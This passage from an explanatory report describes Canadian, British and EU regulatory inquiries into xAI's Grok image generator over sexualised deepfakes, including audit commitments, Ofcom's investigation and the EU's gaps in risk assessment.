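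Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image generator, Grok Imagine, until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused, but they accepted all the other recommendations, agreeing to yearly outside audits, regular monitoring for deepfakes, and quarterly reports with statistics.

Mullick (2026) points out in *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images* that they made these promises to an official who can't fine them or order them to do anything. The other inquiries may have made cooperation worthwhile, since a good record in Canada could help elsewhere. Dufresne considered the complaint unresolved and used the case to call for the power to fine companies and issue orders.

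### The British and EU inquiries

Ofcom's inquiry was still open in early December 2026, almost 11 months after it began. The regulator has sent X legally binding demands for information. According to Digital Policy Alert, it also announced a test of Grok on X in February, using its own accounts and devices. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue, but it has published no finding on Grok.

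Ofcom has won one smaller change. It found that some pornography on X was visible to accounts that hadn't passed an age check, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the fault wasn't directly related to the reports about Grok. On 14 October Ofcom dropped the child-protection part of the case for now, to concentrate on illegal content. Britain's data-protection regulator has been running a separate inquiry into X and xAI since 3 February.

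The EU's inquiry concerns what X did before the scandal. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, and to send the European Commission a separate report before adding a feature that could change those risks substantially. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission says it will examine whether X did this for Grok. It doesn't appear to have reached a decision.

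Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". AI Forensics notes that X did discuss the general risks of generative AI. Vergnolle's study of how Grok and X are connected concludes that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X had to cover it, though X might argue that Grok is a separate product from another company. If the Commission accepts the omission, any platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by treating it as another company's product.

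Meanwhile the EU has banned AI "nudification" systems, with effect from 2 December 2026. Because the ban applies to the AI systems themselves, it could reach Grok's own website and app, which the Digital Services Act doesn't cover and where testers kept finding the worst images. Vergnolle asks whether the EU needed another rule when it hadn't finished enforcing the ones it had, which is a fair complaint about an inquiry in its eleventh month. xAI had already made a voluntary promise on the subject by signing the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists abuse images among the risks to identify.

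### Answers for officials, silence for researchers

xAI's tone has changed since January. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, contrasts the long statement it published after Virginia and Oregon sued with Musk's first reaction, which was to laugh at the images. It is also telling regulators much more about how Grok works than it ever told the press.

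Outside researchers have gained little from this. Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, wrote in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked the group's research into sexualised images on the site. When Canada published its findings in June, xAI didn't immediately respond to reporters. The quarterly reports xAI promised go to the commissioner, and none appears to be public, so people who want to know whether Grok's filters work still have to test them from outside.
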